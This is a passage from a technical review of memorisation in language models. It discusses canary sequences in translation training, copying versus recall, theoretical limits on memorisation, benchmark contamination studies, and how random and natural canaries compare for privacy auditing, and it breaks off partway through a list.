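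| Training data | Languages tested | No exact memorisation found | No approximate memorisation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language on both sides | 370 | 257 | 208 |
| Translation pairs | 146 | 130 | 119 |

The model exactly reproduced at least one same-language sequence in 113 languages (31% of those tested), but at least one translation target in only 11%. Some languages with little data had high memorisation rates, although the researchers found no strong correlation between the amount of data and memorisation.

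These counts of languages could be wrong in both directions. Finding no memorised sequences among 2,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, which would mean 1,500 memorised sequences in a language with a million. A single lucky guess is also enough to count a language as having memorised text, and the researchers report no comparison with unseen text. Cooper and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 0.04% for 50-token continuations of English Wikipedia. At that rate, chance alone would produce at least one match in about 55% of languages. The actual share was 31%, so the false-positive rate must have been lower here, but some of the 113 languages may have been counted only because their text was predictable.

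Kudugunta and colleagues suggest that translation pairs showed less memorisation because the task is harder. The training also differed. Half of it used translation pairs, and the other half used single-language text with a masked objective, in which the model has to supply a hidden stretch of the source. This rewards the model for recalling text it can't see, so the high figure for same-language data is weak evidence about how much a model memorises from matched pairs whose source is fully visible during training.

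Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, had already tested a translation model with partial sources. They trained it on 48.2 million English–German pairs, looked for training targets that it reproduced exactly, and then tried shorter and shorter openings of each source. They counted a pair as memorised if 75% of the source or less was enough to produce the full target. Of 208,242 pairs, 520 met this criterion. The rate was 0.17% for pairs that appeared once in the training data and 0.72% for those that appeared five times, although the second figure is based on only seven memorised pairs.

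One of the 520 had the source "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" and the target "Warum in Peru studieren?", which leaves out the courses. The model gave the same translation when the researchers changed "Spanish" to "University" or "Summer". When they changed "Why" to "You", it translated the whole line, including the courses. Across all the memorised pairs, the output stayed the same in 52% of trials when they changed a word after the decisive opening, compared with 17% when they changed a word within it.

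The Peru example also shows a weakness of this test. "Warum in Peru studieren?" is a correct translation of "Why study in Peru?", so the model could produce it from the opening alone without having memorised it. The memorised behaviour was ignoring the rest of the line. Kudugunta and colleagues' test is stricter because it requires the model to produce text it can't get from the prompt. This distinction disappears for a matched canary made of random tokens, because the model can't work out the last quarter of a random string from the first three quarters.

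Testing with partial sources can also reveal differences that are hard to see with full sources. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained small "student" models on a larger model's translations and compared them with models of the same size trained on the original data. The students produced 3.4% more exact matches with the original targets than the comparison models did, despite not training on those targets directly. They also showed 57% more extractive memorisation, which means producing the training target from too little of the source. The gap in exact matches may be so much smaller because many of them are translations that any good model would produce from the full source.

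### What a model memorises when the input contains the secret

Giving the model only part of the source at test time keeps copied text out of the score, but it doesn't change what the model learned during training, when it had the whole source. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much this matters by fine-tuning capable models on pairs of inputs and responses. The response always contained a secret code, and the loss covered only the response, as in translation. They varied whether the input also contained the code, then measured exposure with the code hidden from the input.

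One of their tasks was to classify customers' questions to a bank. Each of 64 canaries added an invented customer name and a four-digit reference to a real question, and the model had to repeat both in its answer. The input included the reference in the "visible" version and a placeholder for it in the "redacted" version. For another task, they trained models that read images to type a longer code from a screenshot into a search field.

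| Model and task | Code visible in training: median exposure | Code redacted in training: repetitions needed for maximum median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank questions | Below 1.2 after 64 repetitions | 16 (maximum 13.29) |
| Qwen3-14B, questions about financial tables | 0.87 after 512 repetitions | 32 (maximum 13.29) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1.39 after 128 repetitions | 4 (maximum 14.29) |

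Random guessing gives a median exposure of about 1, so the models trained on visible codes retained almost nothing that this test could detect. When trained without any canaries, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.98 on the same codes and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 1.10. With 128 repetitions of each canary, almost half of the image model's training examples were canaries, but it still hadn't learned which code went with which screenshot.

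The models had learned to copy the code from the input. When the researchers left the original code in place, both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reproduced it every time, which could have been either copying or recall. To distinguish the two, the researchers replaced the original with a new code. GPT-OSS-20B then wrote the new code every time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image model, wrote it in 91.2% of cases and never wrote the old one.

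Copying may leave little memorised because training pushes only weakly on tokens the model already predicts well. Suppose a model copies well enough to give each correct token a probability of 0.99. Its loss is then about 0.015 bits per token, compared with about 18 bits for a random token that it can't copy. In a standard language model, each training step pushes up the correct token's score with a strength proportional to one minus that token's probability. This strength is about 0.01 for the copied token and almost 1 for the other, so each repetition pushes the model about a hundred times less towards storing the copied token. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't isolate this cause, but it fits their results.

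*Contrast Matters* (2026) reports a related effect in fine-tuning with worked examples in the prompt. Models trained with examples similar to the question learned less in their weights and blindly copied answers more often than models trained with a contrasting set of examples.

However, models sometimes memorise answers that are visible in the input. *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (2024) covers three models trained to answer questions about scanned documents, where the answer is always on the page. When the researchers removed the answer from the image, the models could still give some of the training answers, including a few that occurred only once in the training set. Finding and reading the right words on a scanned page is harder than copying a labelled code, so a model that often fails at it still has a large loss, which it can reduce by memorising.

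### Codes in disguise

If memorisation depends on how easily the model can copy the secret, a source that encodes the secret should lead to more memorisation than one that states it plainly. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this in an email-rewriting task by giving the code sometimes as a binary number and sometimes as a list of fruit. For the fruit, they kept the first digit, replaced each later digit with the last digit of the sum of that digit and the original digit before it, and looked up the results in a list from apple (0) to mango (9). The code 2893 becomes 2, 0, 7, 2, or "cherry apple kiwi cherry". The input still determines the code, but the model has to work it out.

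They ran a similar comparison on screenshots with four image-reading models. "Direct fruit" replaces each character with its own fruit, while "chained fruit" makes each fruit depend on the previous character too. The table gives median exposure after four repetitions, with the code hidden at test time and a maximum of 14.29:

| Code in the training input | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
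|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Direct fruit | 1.53 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Binary | 2.56 | 6.24 | 6.21 | 1.35 |
| Chained fruit | 2.23 | 6.87 | 5.36 | 1.35 |
| Redacted | 8.01 | 14.29 | 14.29 | 2.21 |

All the encoded versions fall between plain and redacted, and chained fruit scores higher than direct fruit in every model. Simpler manipulations show the same pattern. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, median exposure stayed below 2 when the task was only to reverse blocks of characters. It was 3.05 when every letter and digit moved four places along, and 8.76 when that shift was combined with a reversal of all eight characters. The effect depends heavily on the model. After 128 repetitions with binary codes, InternVL3-8B had reached the maximum exposure of 14.29, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B had reached only 2.71.

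The encoded codes also show a limit of hiding the source at test time. In the email task, two Qwen3 models that had seen each encoded code 64 times could produce all 64 codes from their encodings. But neither model decoded any of 256 new binary codes, and of 256 new fruit codes, one decoded four and the other five. Both could write most of the new codes correctly when the input gave them as plain digits, so the output format wasn't the obstacle. The models had mostly memorised which code went with which encoding instead of learning the conversion. When the researchers gave them the encoding from a different canary, they usually wrote that canary's code.

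A test with the encoding removed would miss this kind of memory. At 64 repetitions, the models could write out none of the codes in such a test, although they had clearly stored something about all of them. Low exposure with the source hidden therefore means that the model didn't connect the secret with the remaining context, but it may still have connected the secret with the source.

### Ordinary translation pairs

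An ordinary translation pair lies between a plain code and a redacted one, because the source determines what the target means but leaves some choice of wording. *Memorisation Cartography* (2023) examines 250 hand-labelled English–Dutch training pairs. Word-for-word translations were closer to the end of the scale where a model does well without training on the pair, while paraphrases and inaccurate translations depended more on memory. A matched pair is the extreme case of word-for-word translation, since its source and target are the same.

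More evidence comes from studies of contamination, which happens when test examples get into the training data and inflate a model's scores. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They resumed training from saved versions and replaced some of the training data with translation test examples. Some models received source and target together, formatted as in the test, and others received only one side. The researchers measured the effect in BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, from 0 to 100.

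Planting the source and target together raised scores by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller. Planting only one side had small and inconsistent effects, and extra copies didn't help. To check whether the models had become better translators, the researchers tested them on the following year's test set, which they had not planted. The gains on the planted set were up to 26 points larger, so most of the improvement came from memorisation.

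Planting source and target as separate pieces of text raised scores more than planting the target alone, though less than planting the complete pair. The effect was larger when both pieces fell in the same training batch. The model also had to know something of the language for copies to inflate its scores. For Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, even 100 copies of each pair produced no real inflation. BLEU measures only what a model writes and would miss fainter traces of memorisation that exposure can detect, so this result doesn't show that models can't memorise generic canaries, whose random tokens belong to no language.

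A model can also recall a memorised target from a source it never saw. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, studied Bloomz, a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on a translation test set called FLORES. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating FLORES into eight of the 15 languages they tested, including Tamil. On two other collections of text, its translations from English into Tamil scored almost zero. It had memorised the Tamil sentences in FLORES without learning to translate into Tamil.

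The researchers then rewrote the sources. When they replaced them with machine translations of the Portuguese versions, Bloomz still scored above 60 when translating into Tamil from five major languages. It scored between 20 and 60 even on some rewritten sources that shared almost no wording with the originals. More overlap with the original wording didn't always lead to a higher score. For Vietnamese, paraphrases overlapped with the original sources about twice as much as the machine translations did, but produced a lower score (62 against 79).

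Tan and colleagues noticed that the altered sources often kept the original names, and suspected that these names triggered the recall. Replacing every name lowered Bloomz's scores by 10 to 20 points. Scores for Llama 3.1 8B, which was reportedly not trained on FLORES, also fell by about 10, because a correct translation of the new names no longer matches the reference. So at most about half of Bloomz's drop can be lost recall.

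*Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (Toutou, Harb and Basta, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a naturally contaminated dataset of Egyptian hieroglyphs and their German translations. Of 50 test targets, 16 also appeared in the training data. Five models scored 29 to 47 BLEU points higher on these than on the other 34. For ten of the 16, the training data paired the same German sentence with at least one almost completely different inscription. The researchers take this as evidence that the models memorised the targets independently of the sources.

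That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Thirteen of the 16 sentences were short medical instructions, such as "Werde fein zermahlen" ("be finely ground"), which repeat dozens of times in the training data. A model can learn such phrases as ordinary vocabulary, and it still has to read enough of the inscription to choose the right one. The other 34 were also harder, so some of the gap would probably remain without contamination.

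Kocyigit and colleagues found that targets alone had little effect, whereas Tan and colleagues found that memorised targets caused the high scores. Differences in how the models were trained can explain this. Kocyigit and colleagues planted the targets as plain text, so the model was never trained to produce them from a source. The models in the other two studies had trained on targets as responses to some input, and a different input with a similar meaning could then make the models produce them. Tan and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on FLORES translations into and out of English. Its scores also rose in most language directions that it hadn't trained on, by up to 16 points.

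In all these cases the models memorised targets even though the source was visible during training. A visible source doesn't prevent memorisation if the exact target is still hard to work out from it, but there is nothing to work out when the source is a plain copy of the target.

### Reading a score on a matched canary

No results have been published for the MADLAD-400 canaries, so how copying affects them has to be inferred. If a model could already copy when it was trained on a canary with the same source and target, memorising the string would have done little to lower its training loss. A low score on a test that shortens or hides the source may then mean only that the model copied during training. The same model might easily memorise an equally random string that was missing from the source, such as a reference number that appears only in the response.

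A high score is much easier to interpret than a low one. The model can't copy tokens that are missing from the prompt, and guessing them is practically impossible, so a model that produces them must have memorised them. As long as the tester leaves those tokens out of the prompt, copying during training can make a model seem less prone to memorisation than it is, but not more.

Copying might matter less for these canaries than for the codes in the OpenAI experiments. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already copy, and they point out that a model starting from random weights might memorise even visible targets if it has not yet learned to copy from its input. Translation models like those in the MADLAD-400 project learn from scratch, so a canary that appears early in training could leave a trace that a later one would not.

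Ordinary translation data also gives a model little practice at copying. The 75% overlap filter had already removed all but the shortest pairs with near-identical sides. When Kudugunta and colleagues later added machine-translated sources, they again removed pairs with similar sides to discourage copying. A matched canary is therefore unusual both because its tokens look like no language and because its target repeats its source, when almost every other translation pair requires a change. If the model gets a matched canary wrong at first, the loss is large, and training could reduce it by teaching the model to copy or to memorise the string. A tester who finds strong memorisation can't tell how much comes from the strange tokens and how much from the identical source and target.

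The masked objective could remove the copying problem. Suppose a canary has 100 random tokens and the trainer hides 50 of them from the source. The model can copy the visible tokens, but the hidden ones carry almost 900 bits that it can't infer from anything else, so it can reduce the loss on them only by memorising them. If the trainer hides a different stretch on each repetition, every token is eventually hidden. Kudugunta and colleagues describe the generic canaries as "monolingual", which might mean that they intended them for masked training, but they don't say so. A developer who uses the canaries should record which objective applied, because the same files could give very different results under different objectives.

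Partial prompts at test time can't make up for copying in training, and they can even hide memorisation. A model that trains on fully visible matched pairs learns that the target ends where the source ends, so after a 50-token prompt it may copy 50 tokens and stop, even if it has memorised the rest. A tester can avoid this by scoring the correct target token by token, instead of letting the model write freely, and comparing the scores with those for held-back random strings cut at the same point.

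A second check measures how well the model copies complete new random strings. If it copies them perfectly, it could have copied the canaries in training too, so a low score on the cut-off versions is weak evidence that it resists memorising. If it makes many mistakes on new strings but none on the canaries, it has memorised something about the canaries that a test with the source removed might miss.

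The most direct comparison would need a new training run. A developer could take a batch of generic canaries, leave half of them matched, and shuffle the targets of the other half so that each random source is paired with another canary's string. Both halves would use the same kind of noise, be repeated equally often, and have sources of the same length. Copying could help the model only on the matched half, so any difference in exposure with the source hidden would measure how much the matching had suppressed memorisation.

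## Why atypical sequences are memorised differently from natural text

Even when a model can't copy a canary, memorising random tokens is different from memorising ordinary text. The model has far more to store, because its knowledge of language doesn't help it predict any of the string. But every token is surprising, and surprising tokens cause the largest corrections in training. The first effect makes random strings harder to memorise, while the second makes them easier. Some experiments find that models memorise unusual text more, and others find that they memorise it less. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as memorisation.

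### How much there is to store

Fifty uniformly random tokens carry about 900 bits, or 18 each. Natural text is much cheaper. If a good model needs 3 bits per token, a 50-token passage costs it 150 bits. What the model learned from other text about spelling, grammar and the subject has saved it the other 750, and to reproduce the passage exactly it needs to store at most the remaining 150. Three bits is only an illustration, but it is about the right size. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, report that a 12-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.75 nats per token on held-out web text, which is about 4 bits. (Nats are the units of loss with natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits.)

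The number of bits in a string also determines how many strings a model can hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models only on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. As the researchers added strings, the total amount memorised rose until the model was full, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete strings. When they changed the vocabulary size or string length, the same figure predicted the totals to within 2% on average. A full model can therefore hold only about a sixth as many tokens if each takes 18 bits to store instead of 3.

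Model capacity probably doesn't limit memorisation of the MADLAD-400 canaries. If each of the 80,400 generic canaries had 50 unique tokens, they would carry 72 million bits in total. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that would fill about 20 million parameters, or 0.2% of the largest MADLAD-400 model. But Morris and colleagues reached that figure by training for a million steps, while a canary may appear only a few times. Whether a canary is memorised therefore depends on how much the model stores each time it trains on the string.

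### How strongly each token corrects the model

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Training corrects these scores first, and the corrections then spread back through the network. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, give the standard formula for the gradient, which is the direction and strength of the correction:

gradient on a token's score = predicted probability − (1 if it is the correct token, 0 if not)

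Training moves each token's score in the direction opposite to its gradient. For a correct token that the model already predicts well, as with copied canaries, the gradient is small, so training raises the token's score only slightly.

The push can never exceed 1, and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 already produces a push of 0.999, so making a token even less probable adds little. The advantage of noise over ordinary text therefore depends on how evenly surprise is spread across the text's tokens. If every token in a passage had a probability of 1/8, the passage would carry 3 bits per token and the average push would be 0.875, not much less than for noise. In real text, many tokens are almost certain and a few are hard to guess. If half the tokens were certain and the other half had a probability of 1/64, the passage would still carry 3 bits per token, but the average push would be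 only 0.49. Random tokens would then have about twice the average push of natural ones, although they carry six times as many bits.

The size of the gradient is only a rough guide to how much a model learns. The changes to the rest of the network depend on its internal state, and common training methods such as Adam rescale each step, so doubling the gradient doesn't double the learning.

The loss on random tokens can also fall a long way before the model has memorised anything. The minimum without memorisation is 18 bits per token (ln 256,000, or about 12.5 nats), which a model reaches only if it treats all tokens as equally likely. A model trained on ordinary text has a higher loss. Suppose it gives 99% of its probability to 1,000 plausible tokens and divides the rest among the other 255,000. Its average loss on a random token is then about 24.5 bits. It can reduce this by more than 6 bits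 just by learning that any token may come next in this kind of text. The loss would fall as much on random strings the model had never seen, so a tester who looked only at the planted canaries would mistake the drop for memorisation.

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, observed these two stages when they trained models repeatedly on a single string of 1,024 random letters. At first the models learned only which letters the string used, and their accuracy rose to the level of guessing at random among those letters. It stayed there for a while, then rose again as the models memorised individual letters.

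The researchers varied the entropy of the strings, which is the average number of bits needed to encode each token, given how often each token occurs. Models did better on low-entropy strings at first, because guessing between two letters is easier than guessing among 26. But they then memorised the high-entropy strings faster, reaching perfect accuracy first on strings that used 13 or 26 different letters and last on those that used two or four. Two of the models, Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B, still hadn't learned the two- and four-letter strings after 100 passes. The same pattern appeared when every string used 26 letters and the researchers lowered the entropy by making "a" more common.

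The models finished memorising the 26-letter string sooner than the two-letter string, even though it holds about 4,800 bits and the two-letter string only 1,024. This is a problem for a simple version of the information argument. The training signal may explain part of the difference. A model that guesses between two letters already gives the correct one a probability of 1/2, so the signal on that letter (one minus its probability) is 0.5, compared with 0.96 for 26 letters. Short sequences also repeat more in the two-letter string. Any particular run of eight letters occurs about four times, so the model needs a longer context to identify its position, whereas eight letters almost always identify a single place in the 26-letter string.

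Speicher and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for many of their results, and their strings have at most 4.7 bits of entropy per token, far below the 18 bits of a generic canary. High entropy per token seems to aid memorisation, but they found that strings with more independently drawn tokens took longer to memorise.

### Whether rare tokens are harder to forget

A model may partly forget a canary as it trains on other data, but this might affect tokens that seldom occur elsewhere less. The gradient pushes an incorrect token's score down with a strength equal to the probability the model gave it. If the model usually gives a rare token a probability of one in ten million, it takes about ten million other tokens to push the score down as hard as one appearance in a canary pushed it up. In many models, a token's input embedding also changes only when the token appears in the input.

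This argument is weaker than the other two. All tokens share most of a network's parameters, so other data can still overwrite the link between one token in a canary and the next. A token the model has seldom seen may also have a poorly developed representation, which could make it harder to learn.

The effects seen in experiments on random strings don't depend on rarity, so those experiments don't settle whether rarity itself affects memorisation. Speicher and colleagues mostly used single Latin letters, which are common tokens, and saw the same two stages with other alphabets. So a string can be quick to memorise just because it is unpredictable. To isolate rarity, a researcher could draw some canaries from the 10,000 most common tokens and others from the 10,000 rarest. Both kinds would carry 13.3 bits per token. If the model retained more of the rare ones after the same amount of further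 training, rarity would matter in its own right.

### When accurate learning requires memorisation

A separate line of theory concerns whether models need to memorise rare examples to be accurate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied this for classification, such as naming the bird in a photograph. The photographs come from many subpopulations, such as a certain species seen from below. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. A model has memorised an example's label if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong if that one example had been left out of the training data.

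Suppose a subpopulation appears only once among *n* training examples. If it makes up about 1/*n* of all data, it will probably appear again, and learning from the single example improves the model's accuracy. If it is much rarer, it is an outlier, and memorising its label brings no significant benefit. The learner can't distinguish these cases from one example, so ignoring the outliers would also mean ignoring the useful rare examples. The most accurate strategy is therefore to memorise both.

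Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so. In its simplest form, it states that

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong

where τ₁ is the average true frequency of a case that appeared exactly once in training. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible cases, where the second most common case is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples appear once. Each one that the learner gets wrong adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit these examples ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible one.

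The theorem assumes that the learner isn't told in advance which cases are common, and not memorising an example meaningfully increases error only if its label can't be inferred from other examples. For photographs and other data that never repeat exactly, Feldman also assumes that learning one example helps with others from the same subpopulation. If cases with a frequency of around 1/*n* make up little of the data, not memorising adds almost no error.

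*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended this reasoning from labels to the contents of the examples. In one of its problems, each example is a long list of zeros and ones. Every subpopulation fixes a few of the values, and the rest are coin flips. Suppose a subpopulation fixes 100 of 10,000 values. A learner with a single example cannot identify which 100 are fixed. To recognise the next member, it has to keep information about a large share of the 10,000, even though 9,900 are irrelevant.

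For problems of this kind, Brown and colleagues prove that any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy must store a constant fraction of all the information in its training data, even after subtracting everything that describes the subpopulations themselves. For a simplified form of next-symbol prediction, they prove that such a learner must store almost all the information in a large subset of the examples. These results hold for every learning method, not just neural networks. However, they only show that the model contains the information, and an attacker may not be able to extract it in a reasonable time.

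A learner needs less of this kind of memorisation as it sees more similar examples. With two examples from the same subpopulation, it can discard every value on which they differ. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows that in the coin-flip problem, the minimum memorisation required drops by a factor of about four with each further example. When the subpopulations are clusters of points scattered around different centres, the minimum falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so ten examples reduce it to about a tenth. Simple learning methods achieve these minimums, apart from logarithmic factors.

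Pure noise falls largely outside both theories. Feldman and colleagues point out that a language model is also a classifier, with the preceding text as the example and the next token as the label, so the results can apply to text. But Brown and colleagues say it is crucial that the examples mix useful and irrelevant information and that the learner cannot tell the two apart. A generic canary contains nothing useful, and it is easy to recognise. After a few tokens from unrelated languages, a model can treat the rest as unpredictable noise without becoming worse at real text.

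Brown and colleagues describe settings in which an accurate learner must memorise entirely useless examples, but only because it can't distinguish them from useful ones. This condition fits a reference number in an ordinary email much better than it fits an atypical sequence. The words around the number resemble those in other emails, and the learner can't predict whether the number will come up again.

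Feldman's theory applies better to noise when the noise is repeated. His full theorem also covers examples that appear two, three or more times, and failing to fit them adds error that depends on how common such examples usually are. If we assume that future data will resemble the training data, a string that appears 100 times in training is likely to appear again, so memorising it should reduce error even if it is gibberish.

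Both theories set a minimum amount that an accurate learner must memorise, and real networks often memorise more. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) note in their survey, *SoK*, that neural networks can fit large datasets whose labels are completely random. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which also contain nothing general to learn. Training lowers the loss on every example, useful or not, so a model with spare capacity can memorise noise even when accuracy doesn't require it.

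### Counting only the unintended bits

Morris and colleagues wanted a measure of memorisation that excludes what a model could have predicted anyway. Their example is a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply may reproduce the answer without having stored it. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of such data:

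unintended memorisation = bits needed to encode the text with the reference model − bits needed when the trained model is also available

The number of bits needed to encode a text with a model is the model's total loss on that text, measured in bits. Unintended memorisation is the number needed with the reference model minus the number needed with whichever of the reference and trained models gives the text a higher probability, so it is never negative. If a passage takes 150 bits with the reference model and 60 with the trained model, unintended memorisation is 90 bits. Random strings don't require a reference model, because their exact distribution is known and the bits needed to encode them can be calculated directly.

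The researchers then trained models on 64-token passages of web text, with all duplicates removed. They scored each passage by how rare its words were in the training data. Among passages with any unintended memorisation, those with rarer words tended to have more of it. Of the 20 most memorised passages, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the dataset was mostly English. The passage with the highest rarity score was in Japanese and was the third most memorised. The 20-million-parameter model reproduced the whole passage from a single token.

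A token that occurs in only one training passage can work like a label for that passage, which may be why a single token was enough. The result suggests that generic canaries could be easy to trigger too, but a Japanese sentence has grammar and repeated characters, so it is much easier to predict than uniform noise once the model has learned a little Japanese. The model also seems to have seen each passage far more often than it would see a canary. Morris and colleagues report 260,000 training passages in one place and 65,536 in others. If they used the same million steps of 2,048 sequences as for the random strings, the model saw each passage thousands of times with either count.

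Random strings in the training data were also easier to identify than text passages. For text, the model's losses on training and unseen passages overlapped heavily, because some passages are easier to predict than others. Unseen random strings all have about the same loss, so even a modest reduction stands out. In the text experiments, membership inference was always at least as easy as extraction. In some cases it scored 0.97 out of 1 on models from which the researchers couldn't extract a single passage.

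### Evidence that ordinary text is easier to recall

Studies that count exact reproduction tend to reach the opposite conclusion. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web passages, prompted it with the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked the next 50. It reproduced 0.17% of them exactly. It reproduced some passages in all three training runs, and a larger Pythia model also reproduced most of the passages it had memorised. These passages had low perplexity and compressed well with zlib, a standard compression program, which means they were repetitive or formulaic. The dataset had no duplicate passages, so duplication couldn't explain the result.

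The low perplexity is partly a result of memorisation, because Borkar and colleagues measured it with the model they had trained on the same passages. The zlib result doesn't have this problem. But low entropy can't be the whole explanation, because models from the Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 families all tended to memorise compressible passages, yet no two families memorised the same passage.

Zhang and Emami divided ordinary training sequences into three groups by how frequent their tokens were, then measured the total loss on the end of each sequence given its beginning. To vary the pressure to memorise, they trained some models with the standard method and others with an additional loss term that favours very confident predictions.

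| Frequency of the tokens | Loss with standard training | Loss with added pressure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

Zhang and Emami conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorise, citing the higher loss of rare ones at every level of pressure. But total loss has the same weakness as raw perplexity, because common words are easier to predict even without memorisation. The middle-frequency group also had a slightly lower loss than the most frequent one. Loss fell most for the rare sequences as pressure increased, but without unseen sequences for comparison, these reductions don't show how much the model memorised.

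*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, reports a similar relationship called the "Entropy-Memorization Law", in which the entropy of data is linearly related to its memorisation score and simpler data is easier to memorise.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, ran a more controlled experiment. They took 100 passages of 256 tokens from web pages published after the Pythia models' training data cutoff, and made a second set by shuffling the tokens in each passage. They resumed training from saved versions of the models and inserted some of the sequences into the training data. To measure memorisation, they prompted the model with many different parts of each sequence and recorded the longest continuation it reproduced exactly.

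After a single exposure, the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced up to 12 tokens of the original passages on average, but only about 5 of the shuffled ones. With 20 or 40 exposures, smaller models also reproduced longer stretches of the originals in all but one comparison. Yet perplexity fell faster on the shuffled sequences that the models memorised than on the originals. Some of this fall may have come from the models learning to predict shuffled text in general, as with the random letters.

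The researchers also found that an otherwise identical model, trained without the inserted sequences, correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens. A model seems to store only part of a natural passage and to fill the gaps with its ordinary knowledge of language. It can close a bracket or finish a common phrase without having stored that token. A shuffled passage has far fewer tokens that the model can predict this way, so a single missing token can end the match.

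### Separating recall from stored information

The conflict becomes smaller when recall and storage are counted separately. Like exposure, unintended memorisation reflects how much training on a text reduced its cost, while extraction depends on the cost that remains. These invented figures for two 50-token texts show how far the two can diverge:

| | Natural passage | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
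| Bits needed without training on the text | 150 | 898 |
| Bits needed after training on it | 60 | 500 |
| Bits stored | 90 | 398 |
| Typical probability of each token after training | 0.44 | 0.001 |

The model has stored more than four times as much information about the random string. But a typical token of the natural passage now has a probability of 0.44, which will often make it the most likely choice, while the probability of a random token is still only 0.001. An extraction test would probably recover long stretches of the natural passage and none of the random string.

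The same arithmetic makes the results of Huang and colleagues look less one-sided. If an ordinary token takes 4 bits to encode and a shuffled one takes 10, then 12 ordinary tokens take 48 bits and 5 shuffled tokens take 50. These bit counts are guesses, and the model could have predicted some of the tokens without having seen the passage. But a model that recalls fewer than half as many shuffled tokens hasn't necessarily stored less information.

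*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das et al., 2025) showed that the choice of measure can reverse the result within a single experiment. Mistral-7B was trained on strings from an artificial language whose grammar makes some strings much more frequent than others. By one measure, which counts a string as memorised once its loss falls below a fixed threshold, the model memorised a frequent string after 6 passes through the data, a less frequent one after 10 and a rare one after 12.

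For the other two measures, the researchers trained a second model without the string. The counterfactual measure counts a string as memorised once the first model's loss on it is lower than the second model's at the same stage of training. The contextual measure is stricter and requires a lower loss than the second model ever reaches. Both measures reversed the order, so the rare string was memorised first. A frequent string shares more of its structure with other strings, so a model can learn to predict it well without ever seeing it.

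When Ghosh and colleagues compared the most frequent tenth of the strings with the least frequent tenth, the fixed threshold made the frequent strings look more memorised, while the other measures showed almost no difference. For a high-entropy language, no string had a loss below the threshold when the model had learned the language best, although the contextual and counterfactual measures counted nearly all of the strings as memorised. This problem would be more extreme for a generic canary.

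The contextual and counterfactual scores are proportions, not numbers of bits. A fall from 18 bits per token to 9 and a fall from 3 to 1.5 both give a score of 0.5, although the first fall is six times as large. A model can therefore store more information about rare strings than about frequent ones even when their scores are equal.

Most of this evidence suggests that, given the same number of exposures, a model stores at least as many bits about an unpredictable string as about a predictable one. But the evidence comes mainly from experiments with random letters, artificial grammars and small models trained for many passes. Tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 256,000 carry far more bits each than the tokens in any of these strings, and a model trained on such a canary only a few times may learn little about it except that it is noise.

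## Experiments that compare random canaries with more natural ones

Several research groups have compared random canaries with more natural ones by training language models on both. They disagree about which kind is easier to detect, partly because they mean different things by "random". In some experiments a random canary is a real conversation with one random token at the end, and in others it is a string of 60 random tokens. The groups also use different tests, and one test can easily detect a canary that another misses.

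### Random tokens and the least expected tokens

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for the canaries that are easiest to detect. Each of their 1,000 canaries was a real conversation followed by a one-token secret. They fine-tuned ten models on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which people describe themselves. They computed the loss on each canary only over the secret, and trained the models on each canary about once. To detect canaries, they used a simple loss threshold, set so that 1% of unseen canaries passed it.

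The researchers chose the secrets in five ways:

- **Random:** any token in the vocabulary, with equal probability.
- **Rarest token:** one of the least common tokens in the fine-tuning data.
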